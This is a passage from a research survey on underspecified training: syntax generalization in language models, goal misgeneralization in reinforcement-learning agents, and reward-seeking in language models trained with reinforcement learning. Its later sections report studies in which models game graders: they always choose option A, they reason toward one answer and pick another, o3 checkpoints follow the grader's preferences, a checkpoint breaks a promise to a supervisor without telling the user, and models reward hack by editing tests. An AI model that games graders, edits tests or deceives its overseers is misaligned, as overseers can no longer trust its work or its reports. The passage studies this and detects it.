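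|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.45 | 5.76 | 0.79 |
| German | 1.68 | 2.69 | 0.77 |
| Russian | 1.04 | 1.64 | 0.14 |
| Japanese | 0.53 | 0.13 | −0.26 |

With no shared tokens, the gain was not statistically reliable for any language, even when both stages were in English and the grammar was identical. Japanese gave no reliable gain in any condition. On a second test, with only 130 sentence pairs from natural text, English gave a gain of 8.5 points and no other language had a reliable effect.

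Yamaguchi and colleagues describe 1,000 shared tokens as a minimal link between the languages, but those tokens make up about 60% of the running text in the English corpora. The comparison shows that the transfer doesn't require rare words, but it doesn't show that a small overlap between the languages is enough.

The transformer layers were frozen in the second stage, so the network could adapt mainly by changing its word vectors. Without shared tokens, it had to learn new vectors for the whole vocabulary that worked with layers fitted to the old ones. The results therefore don't establish that networks learn syntax only as facts about particular words.

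mT5, which had learned both languages in pretraining, transferred much more. Mueller, Frank and colleagues fine-tuned it on English questions, with German sentences only to copy, and then asked for German questions. It almost always fronted the correct auxiliary but usually left a copy in its old place. For German passives, it moved the right noun and then followed the English recipe, even inserting the English words "was" and "by". It had apparently learned a procedure for finding and moving the right phrase, which it applied to German without adjusting it to German grammar.

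### Rules inferred from a prompt

A large language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, gave ten models up to eight ambiguous examples of question formation or tense reinflection, followed by a test sentence. All the models were trained on vast amounts of English, so they had far more evidence about its grammar than the small networks. Even so, several that did well on familiar sentence types did much worse when the rules gave different answers.

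Size did not explain the differences. CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 further trained on code, clearly beat a Llama 2 model twice its size on questions. The best of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models had also been trained on a lot of code. The researchers suggest that code favors the hierarchical rule because programs are full of nested structures and long-distance dependencies. That is plausible, but the models also differed in other ways, including how much training they had and whether it included instructions.

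The GPT-3.5 model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback generalized worse than comparable models, although it did as well on familiar sentences. Mueller, Webson and colleagues call this finding preliminary because they could not vary that training while keeping the rest of the model the same.

Some of the errors came from a third rule. Each test sentence had one positive auxiliary and one negative one, such as "have" and "haven't", and when the best GPT-3.5 model made an error, it mostly fronted the positive one. As with the word-specific habits in Yedetore and colleagues' networks, a low score here doesn't mean the model was following the linear rule.

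Asking the models to analyze each sentence before answering did not reliably help. On questions, it tended to raise accuracy on familiar types but not on the withheld ones. The models also did the task that Bhaskar and colleagues had used, judging whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where the word-overlap shortcut fails, written analysis lowered the accuracy of eight of the ten models, in one case from 82% to 2%.

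These models are now several generations old, and GPT-5.4's scores suggest that current ones are much better at English questions. But recognizing the grammatical sentence in a pair is easier than inferring the intended rule from a few ambiguous examples. A newer comparison, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), found that models tend to generalize better from information in a prompt than from fine-tuning on it. It tested factual knowledge, such as inferences from documents, so it does not show which method is more likely to lead a model to the hierarchical rule.

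## Reinforcement learning agents that learn the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a number, the reward, after each action. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy π to increase its expected total reward,

V(π) = E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)], summed over the steps t,

where R is the reward function, sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at step t, and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Two reward functions can favor the same behavior throughout training and different behavior in a new environment.

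### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, define the failure by comparing policies. Let π_R be a policy that maximizes the intended reward R. An agent with policy π misgeneralizes its goal if there is another reward function R′ for which

in the training environments, π ≈ π_R′ ≈ π_R,

in the new environments, π ≈ π_R′ but π ≉ π_R.

In training, the agent is close to optimal for both R and R′. In the new environments, it competently pursues R′ even where different behavior would earn more reward under R. R′ might reward moving right or, in a language model, producing whatever the model predicts its grader will reward.

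Goal misgeneralization differs from reward misspecification, in which an agent behaves badly but scores well by exploiting a flawed reward function. An agent that misgeneralizes its goal scores badly even though the reward function is correct, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

Goal misgeneralization also differs from a loss of competence. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) showed both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit colored spheres in a particular order by following a bot that knew the order. The agent got stuck when they turned its view upside down, but when they swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the bot skillfully around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. It did far worse than an agent acting at random, even though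 its inputs included the rewards it had just received.

Making an agent more capable may not correct a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the example of an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and scoring those results with a learned estimate of reward. If the estimate is biased, better predictions can make the agent more effective at reaching the wrong outcome.

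*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a proof that an agent can perform perfectly in training and still have the wrong goal. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but in some other situation every optimal policy for the second goal is very bad for the first. An agent that competently pursues the second goal everywhere will do perfectly in training but do very badly at the first goal in that other situation. The proof does not show how likely training is to produce this agent, which depends on the learner's inductive bias.

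### CoinRun

jbkjr and Langosco described the first demonstrations in a 2021 forum post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, and the conference paper by Langosco and colleagues followed in 2022. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them.

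In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the hazards, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

An agent with this failure can still collect a large share of the coins, because many lie on its route. When Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it, so the coin may have had a slight influence. Shah and colleagues found almost no difference when they made the coin invisible in their own version.

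Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each level, and the trained agent could then find coins anywhere. These levels are disambiguating examples because running to the end no longer guarantees getting the coin. But the variety needed depends on the task. In a maze game with cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in a fairly large region.

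The agent could have learned to go to the wall at the end of the level or just to move right. To tell which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went through it in all 114 cases. The part of the network that estimates future reward, known as the critic, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

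An agent can learn the wrong goal even if that goal doesn't match the reward perfectly in training. In another of their games, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

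### Color, shape and the random seed

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time when given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, which suggests it had learned to seek yellow objects rather than lines.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a less intuitive explanation. In the original setup, shrinking the image for the agent made the line invisible about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. After fixing this, they trained 100 agents that differed only in their seed, which set the initial weights and the training levels. Most agents still preferred the gem to a red line, meaning they reached it first more often. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others the gem, although most agents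 in both groups remained competent.

A digital image stores red, green and blue separately, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either the red or the green values, and nothing in training favors one over the other. In mazes with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green line and a red one accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. The apparent preference for yellow is therefore partly an arbitrary choice between the red and green values.

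Some outcomes were too rare to appear in a small set of runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

### Shields and apples

Shah and colleagues' gridworld experiment, also from 2022, shows how a goal can fit the early part of a task and fail later. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. If the agent is carrying a shield, the collision destroys the monster and the shield instead. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain and then switch to apples.

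They trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on the shortest episodes rarely saw a grid without them. In the longer test, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples. The agents trained on 100 steps had seen grids without monsters, and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

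The shortest episodes did contain evidence for the intended goal, since the agent received points for apples and never for shields. The two goals were not strictly equivalent in training, unlike the two rules for English questions, which are equivalent on ambiguous pairs. But overvaluing shields reduced the agent's reward too little for training to correct it.

An agent can also bring about the unfamiliar situation itself. In another of Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent that never stopped learning earned points by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. At first it chopped so few that chopping faster always earned more points. It then became fast enough to cut down every tree, and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

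The agents in CoinRun, the mazes and these gridworlds were convolutional networks, not transformers. Shah and colleagues' examples also include two language models, which are transformers. One is InstructGPT, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store after training on human preferences. They list it only as a possible case, because the people who rated its answers in training may have preferred such advice. The other, Gopher, learned its task from a prompt rather than from rewards. The prompt contained ten arithmetic problems, each with two unknown variables whose values the computer asked for before answering. Gopher handled problems with one or three unknowns correctly, but when told to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked "What's 6?"

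### Learning more than one reward function

If the training data fit several reward functions, an agent could learn more than one of them and then find out which is right. Armstrong and colleagues tried this on CoinRun with Aligned AI's ACE method. The agent first trained on ordinary levels, which have the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere and recorded what it saw, without receiving any reward.

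ACE compared these recordings with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could look at a high-scoring image for each function and pick the function that was intended. The agent then trained on the new levels with the chosen function as its reward.

| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
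|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximizing the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose a candidate | 71.70% |

The improvement is limited, as the best agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The method also needs images from the new environment, and the intended goal has to be among the candidates. The person's choice supplies information that training lacked, so the method reduces the need for human feedback but doesn't remove it. Armstrong and colleagues do not explain how ACE generates its candidates, because the algorithm is proprietary. They describe a similar published method for classifiers, which trains several outputs on the same labeled data and trains them to make different predictions on unlabeled data.

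### Training on levels with high regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, look for training levels that expose a wrong goal. For a level θ, the regret of a policy π is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. Regret is the reward that the policy loses compared with the best possible policy on that level. Minimax-regret training sets up a contest in which an adversary chooses levels to make the agent's regret as large as possible, while the agent learns to make it small.

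Suppose a mouse has learned to go to the top left corner of a maze because the cheese is usually there. Its regret is zero when the cheese is in the corner and high when the cheese is somewhere else within reach. The adversary therefore picks more levels of the second kind, and the mouse has to learn to find the cheese. The adversary doesn't need a description of the wrong goal. If it looked for levels with low reward instead of high regret, it might choose mazes in which the cheese is unreachable. Regret is zero in those mazes because no policy could do better.

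Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare this with ordinary training, which maximizes average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Let α be the share of training levels on which the two goals conflict, and scale the total reward on each level to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then loses at most α on average, or 0.001 if the goals conflict on one training level in a thousand. In practice, training only gets within some distance ε of the best possible average, so it can end with this policy if α is no larger than ε. If the goals conflict on a share β of levels after deployment, and the policy loses more than C on each of those levels, its average loss is greater than βC.

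In theory, minimax-regret training prevents an agent from learning the wrong goal. If the agent can observe the whole level, some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has an average regret of at most ε on any mix of the levels available to the adversary. This guarantee assumes that the adversary always finds the levels with the highest regret.

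In practice, the methods have to search for those levels and estimate regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the methods on three small maze games, varying the share of training levels on which the goals conflict. With ordinary training, agents learned the wrong goal in two of the games unless this share reached about 10%. In the third game, about 1% was enough to prevent this. In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. The strongest method, which edited existing levels and calculated regret exactly, avoided the wrong goal in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

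Calculating regret exactly requires a program that can solve each level, and such programs are rarely available outside simple games. A more practical estimate uses the highest reward the agent has obtained on the level. In the game with keys and chests, the agent rarely did well by chance on the important levels, so this estimate could be much too low. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training in that game.

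The approach also assumes that the adversary can produce levels on which the goals conflict, and that the reward is correct on those levels. When the original mix contained no such levels, the method succeeded only if its edits could create them. Minimax regret therefore works by finding and repeating levels that distinguish the goals, and does not make an agent prefer the intended goal without them. Like the earlier maze agents, these agents were convolutional networks.

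### Predicting preferences from the training history

Both remedies use new information to correct a goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether an agent's behavior in new situations can be predicted from its training tasks. Their agents, also convolutional networks, saw images of 8 × 8 mazes containing an object such as a red cross. They gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step.

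The training objects combined three colors and four shapes. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations, then trained eight copies of each agent further, each copy on a different red or black object. This gave 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with a color or shape that had never been a training goal. For each pair, they ran 100 episodes and recorded which object the agent reached first, if either.

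They first asked whether the choices were coherent. Suppose each object A has a score, and the agent chooses A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B))).

No such scores could fit an agent that usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Brown and Young fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict its choices on the rest. Excluding near-ties, they correctly predicted the more frequent choice for an average of 89.73% of held-out pairs. The average covers nearly 300 agents, including 190 others that Brown and Young trained mostly with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

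This behavior is striking because training never required the agents to choose between two rewarded objects. But it doesn't show that they weigh outcomes, since an agent could behave this way if some objects activated its visual features more strongly than others.

Shape usually influenced the choices more than color, in line with earlier findings about convolutional networks. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the color of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which were also convolutional, had seemed to prefer color, so the preference depends on how the objects look as well as on the type of network.

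Preferences from the first stage often persisted through the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still had a stronger preference for blue objects and diamonds than an agent trained only on red crosses. If the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger and the agent learned a weaker preference for the new feature. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses learned only a weak preference for crosses, because it could already reach the new goal by going to red objects.

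Brown and Young's latent policy gradient model accounts for these effects with ten numbers per agent, one for each color and shape. Let φ be a list that marks an object's features with 1 and all others with 0, and let w be the agent's ten numbers. The value of the object is

v = φ · Sw,

where the matrix S sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects others. The predicted probability of reaching an object on its own is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). The model simulates each training stage by gradually changing w to make the agent reach its goal more often, with an added term that stops the goal's value at 1/τ. Without distractors, a fully completed stage changes w to

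w + [(1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

The size of the change depends on how far the goal's current value v is from 1/τ. A simplified calculation shows the consequences. Suppose all features start at zero, gain value equally easily and do not affect one another, and each stage ends when its goal has a value of 1:

| Training goals | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
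| Red diamond | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In the third row, the red cross already has a value of 0.50 when the second stage begins, only because it is red. Training adds the missing 0.50 and divides it equally between red and cross. The diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage reduces it. Reversing the order of the stages swaps the values of the two shapes. Brown and Young observed such order effects in agents whose two goals shared a feature.

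The full model uses one set of 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. Brown and Young measured its error by the KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones exactly:

| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for each outcome | 0.368 |
| Model using only the last training stage | 0.204 |
| Model ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 |
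| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Feature values fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.125 |

The last row is the lowest error possible for any model that adds separate values for color and shape. Latent policy gradients achieve 89% of the possible improvement over equal probabilities, without fitting separate values to each agent. The model also worked on kinds of training it had not been fitted to. With parameters fitted only to one-stage agents, its error on two-stage agents was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal probabilities. The earlier stage clearly matters, but its place in the order has little additional effect on average.

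The model predicted the preferred object correctly in 87.71% of cases, but in only 79.03% when Brown and Young left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Leaving those episodes out cannot change which of two objects the model favors, so the lower score must come from counting a different set of pairs, probably with more pairs whose objects the agent rarely reached.

These predictions still depend on observing how similar agents choose between objects. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that the many related training histories serve a similar purpose to extra seeds. This is reasonable for averages but less convincing for individual agents, given how much seeds mattered in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments. All the tests used mazes and at most two training stages, so the model may not work for other tasks or networks.

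### Whether the agent really has a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no one can objectively measure whether a system is pursuing a goal. In their view, such a measurement shows only how well a chosen model fits the system. A mouse that runs toward cheese might want that piece, any cheese or relief from hunger, and all three goals can predict the same path. In a maze without cheese, every path is equally good, so random wandering looks like optimal pursuit of cheese.

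The maze experiments partly support this objection. The first results fit the description "the agent pursues yellow objects", but later tests suggested that the agent was responding to color channels. An observer who sees only some of an agent's behavior also faces an underspecification problem. Langosco and colleagues note the parallel with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward function from behavior and may find several that fit.

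*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* treats a claim about an agent's goal as a prediction of what the agent will do in new circumstances, so the claim can be tested. "Move to the wall" and "move right" gave different predictions once the CoinRun agent could pass through the wall, and the agent kept moving right. Further tests can rule out more descriptions of the goal, although they may never leave only one.

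Shah and colleagues count behavior as consistent with a goal if it achieves that goal well, whether or not the network represents the goal internally. They accept that several goals may fit the same behavior. This definition is enough to establish the failures in the experiments. For example, the CoinRun agent skipped coins while skillfully avoiding hazards, whichever goal we attribute to it.

Predicting behavior in very different situations requires the stronger claim that a policy plans toward an internally represented goal. Ngo and colleagues say a policy does this if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to certain outcomes. Some agents are built to plan this way. Researchers don't yet know how much a single network plans implicitly when it learns to map observations directly to actions, as the CoinRun agent does.

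Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test that does not require looking inside the network. It compares how probable an agent's path is if the agent is pursuing one of a list of possible goals with how probable the path is under policies that need not pursue any. In a small gridworld, the test assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that kept going to the goal's old location, and a probability of only 0.07 to a policy that got stuck after the starting point changed. The test distinguishes competent pursuit of a goal from loss of competence, but it does not address Rajcic and Søgaard's objection, because someone still has to choose the list of goals. The calculation also becomes impractical in large environments.

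An experimenter can, in principle, identify an agent's goal by designing environments and observing what it does in them. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the agent must pursue its goal optimally and generalize perfectly to new environments, and the experimenter must be able to observe everything relevant. These conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

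## Language models whose rewards fit several aims

Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning on tasks such as math and programming. The model writes a response, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The grader can be a person, another model, or a program that checks the final answer. Even if the grader scores every response correctly, the scores may fit more than one aim.

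### When the correct answer is always A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 math word problems into multiple-choice questions with four options. They trained ten models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on two versions, one with the options shuffled and one with the correct answer always at A. The second version rewarded only correct answers, but a model could earn the reward either by solving the problem or by always choosing A.

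They then tested the models on 135 new questions with shuffled options. After the always-A training, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the answers right, about the same as guessing. It got 67% right when trained on shuffled options instead. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% right, compared with 82% without the always-A training. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems. Ability alone does not explain the difference, since the Llama model was also good at these problems.

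The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so Mishra and colleagues could check whether the models could still do the math. In one question, Qwen2.5 3B correctly worked out that two prices differed by $2, which was option D, but then answered A. To count such cases, the researchers extracted the final number from the reasoning and, separately, had another language model judge whether the reasoning supported the right answer. The table shows the share of all test questions with correct reasoning and a wrong choice.

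| Model | Number check, shuffled training | Number check, always-A training | Judge, shuffled training | Judge, always-A training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.5% | 4.9% | 21.7% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 2.2% | 29.1% |

A model that always chose A would get about three quarters of the questions wrong, so 65.9% is close to the maximum. The two checks' results differ considerably, and those for the smallest model suggest that the judge sometimes credits poor reasoning. But both checks' results rose sharply in the middle-sized models. The grader had scored only the format and the chosen letter, so nothing in training required the letter to match the reasoning. The first stage of training may also have favored the shortcut, because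 the models had to answer with only a letter.

The habit of choosing A also appeared outside math. On 50 questions from subjects such as biology and management, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 77% of the time, up from 27%. Mishra and colleagues also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and by honest work. In 50 samples, it chose killing 84% of the time when killing was option A and never when it was option B, so the model was following the answer's position rather than its content.

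After 200 more training steps with shuffled options, some models returned to normal and others did not. Two of the three Qwen2.5 1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time on questions from other subjects, and when killing was option A, the model still chose it in 70% of samples. These side tests are small, and few real datasets have so strong a pattern, but checking this dataset's labels or rewards would have found no errors.

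### Why pleasing the grader looks like doing the task

Shuffling the answer options exposes a preference for option A. The aim of giving whatever response the grader rewards most is harder to expose, because it refers to the grader itself. If the grading is right, the grader gives the most reward to the response the developers intend on every training task. A model that works out what its developers want then gives the same responses, and earns the same reward, as a model that works out what its grader will reward.

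Langosco and colleagues largely corrected the CoinRun agent by moving the coin in a few training levels. Adding disambiguating examples does not work the same way here. On any task where i(x) and g(x) differ, the reward goes to g(x) by definition, so the task trains the model to follow the grader. More varied training can penalize a model that mispredicts what the grader rewards, but not one that predicts it correctly.

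*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. A model can have habits that score well without being reward-seeking in this sense. Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking, which is exploiting flaws in the grading. A model could learn one such trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without any general tendency to consider the grader.

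Whether a model learns to seek reward or to do the intended task matters when grading is flawed or absent. A reward-seeking model has no reason to do the intended task once its grader rewards something else, and it may do well on safety tests only because it predicts what the testers reward. Training against a particular bad behavior might teach the model only what graders check for in that situation.

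Some models mention their graders in their written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. In one test, a user asked for an odd number, but metadata visible to the model showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number. Across tests designed to elicit such behavior, two of these versions reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

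Written reasoning is an unreliable measure because a model may act on a belief without mentioning it, or mention a belief that has no effect on its action. If the prompt states the grader's preference, a capable model may also recognize the conflict between that preference and the users' as a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and chose the style of code that users preferred.

### Giving a model opposite beliefs

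Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs through fine-tuning. They had a language model write thousands of news articles, memos, training manuals and other documents set in a world where, for example, OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards double quotation marks around text in a program. They trained the model under study to predict the words of these documents, then gave it ordinary programming tasks. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed a model acting on this, so the model under study had no example to imitate.

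They picked three choices in Python code that have no right answer: single or double quotation marks, two ways of building a list, and two ways of handling errors. The documents described the preferences of the grader, the users of language models and OpenAI's leadership. As a control that should carry little weight, the documents also described a fictional European law on code style.

Their first attempt, which used documents about one authority at a time, failed. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European law prefers one way of building lists, this model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and it adopted that style. Its behavior changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. Belief transfer would also confound a test that used only documents about the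 grader, since a model that only cares about users might infer that users like whatever the grader rewards.

Describing two authorities with opposite preferences solves this problem. Let f be a feature, such as double quotation marks, and ¬f its alternative. One copy of the model learns that the grader G prefers f and the developers D prefer ¬f. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of programs with feature f, the gap is

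R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f).

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, and one that always follows the developers has a gap of −1. A gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both or gives them equal weight, so the gap measures only their relative influence.

The plain difference also understates changes in a feature that is already very common or very rare. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues therefore use

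logit R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − logit R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f),

where logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)). On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.41 and a rise from 95% to 99% as 1.65. They slightly adjust the observed rates so that 0% and 100% do not give infinite values.

### Tests on models with known aims

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they had the model role-play loyalty to that authority, kept the transcripts in which it acted on that loyalty, and rewrote its reasoning to present the loyalty as its own aim. They then fine-tuned the model on the edited transcripts.

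On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three models. The version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points between the grader and users on the list feature. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The original model already leaned toward the grader, and the user-pleasing version had learned its role least thoroughly, though it had still moved toward users. This suggests that the change in the gap from the original model is more reliable than the gap's sign. The change is also a better measure because one authority's documents may be more convincing than another's.

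Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to reward hack. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained them on programming tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. In gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favor of the grader on the list feature rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b learned to hack more thoroughly than Kimi K2.5. The fine-tuning documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest the models had learned something more general about satisfying graders.

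### How o3 changed during training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run of o3. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 models from each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of programming tasks. On average, the gap in favor of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints against each of the other three authorities.

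The comparisons without the grader help rule out the possibility that later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better. In that case, the gaps between users, leadership and European law should also have grown, but they changed comparatively little. The increase in the gaps involving the grader was clear on short programming tasks and in a scenario about keeping a promise, but mixed on longer programming exercises and on tasks that included a moral dilemma.

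Højmark and colleagues then replaced code style with honesty. In the promise scenario, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and can then complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewards completing tasks and leaders who demand honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, and the last column converts the two rates into a log-odds gap.

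| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before the fine-tuning, so the first set of documents did not teach it to lie. The large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. In a second scenario, where the model had to decide whether to falsify a regulatory report, the gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

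In a transcript the researchers selected as a clear example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats broken promises as serious failures. It reasoned that the grader would run tests, that honesty would make the tests fail, and that breaking the promise would be deception. It then broke the promise without telling the user.

### What the gap leaves unknown

A large gap does not show why a model follows its grader. One model might value approval for its own sake, while another might seek it to avoid modification or gain influence later. Both would change their behavior when their beliefs about the grader changed, but they could act very differently once the grader had no power over them, since the second model would no longer have a reason to please it.

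The result also comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. Højmark and colleagues assume that fine-tuning changed only the intended beliefs, but they did not compare the models' responses to a broad range of unrelated prompts before and after fine-tuning. Future models might also detect edits to their beliefs. The researchers had to adjust the documents and training repeatedly before the method worked, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model is not reward-seeking or that the fine-tuning failed to change its beliefs.

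This ambiguity affects the one attempt at replication so far. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the method may need further adjustment for that model. Either way, the o3 result is not yet evidence that reinforcement learning generally has this effect.

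### Why varied training could favor reward-seeking

Several researchers have tried to explain mathematically why a tendency becomes more common during reinforcement learning. One approach borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each response by a factor w, which averages 1 over all responses. Let s measure how strongly a response shows some trait, and let Δs be the change in s for that response. Then

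change in the average of s = Cov(w, s) + E[w·Δs].

The first term is positive if training reinforces responses that have the trait. If 10% of responses mention the grader and an update makes each of them 1.2 times as probable, the share rises to 12%. The trait can spread without causing the reward, as long as it occurs in responses that earn it. The second term covers changes in the trait within a given response, such as when an update changes the network's internal activity on the same words.

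*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on 15 features of a model's internal activity as it trained on math problems. The researchers updated only the layers after the one they measured, so the features of a given response could not change and the second term was zero. The equation accurately described how the features' averages changed over 20 training steps, although the reward depended only on whether the answers were correct.

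Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Arguments about such changes have so far been mostly qualitative, and the framework is meant to let researchers test them. An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, proposes that variety in the training environments may be one such pressure, making reward-seeking more likely.

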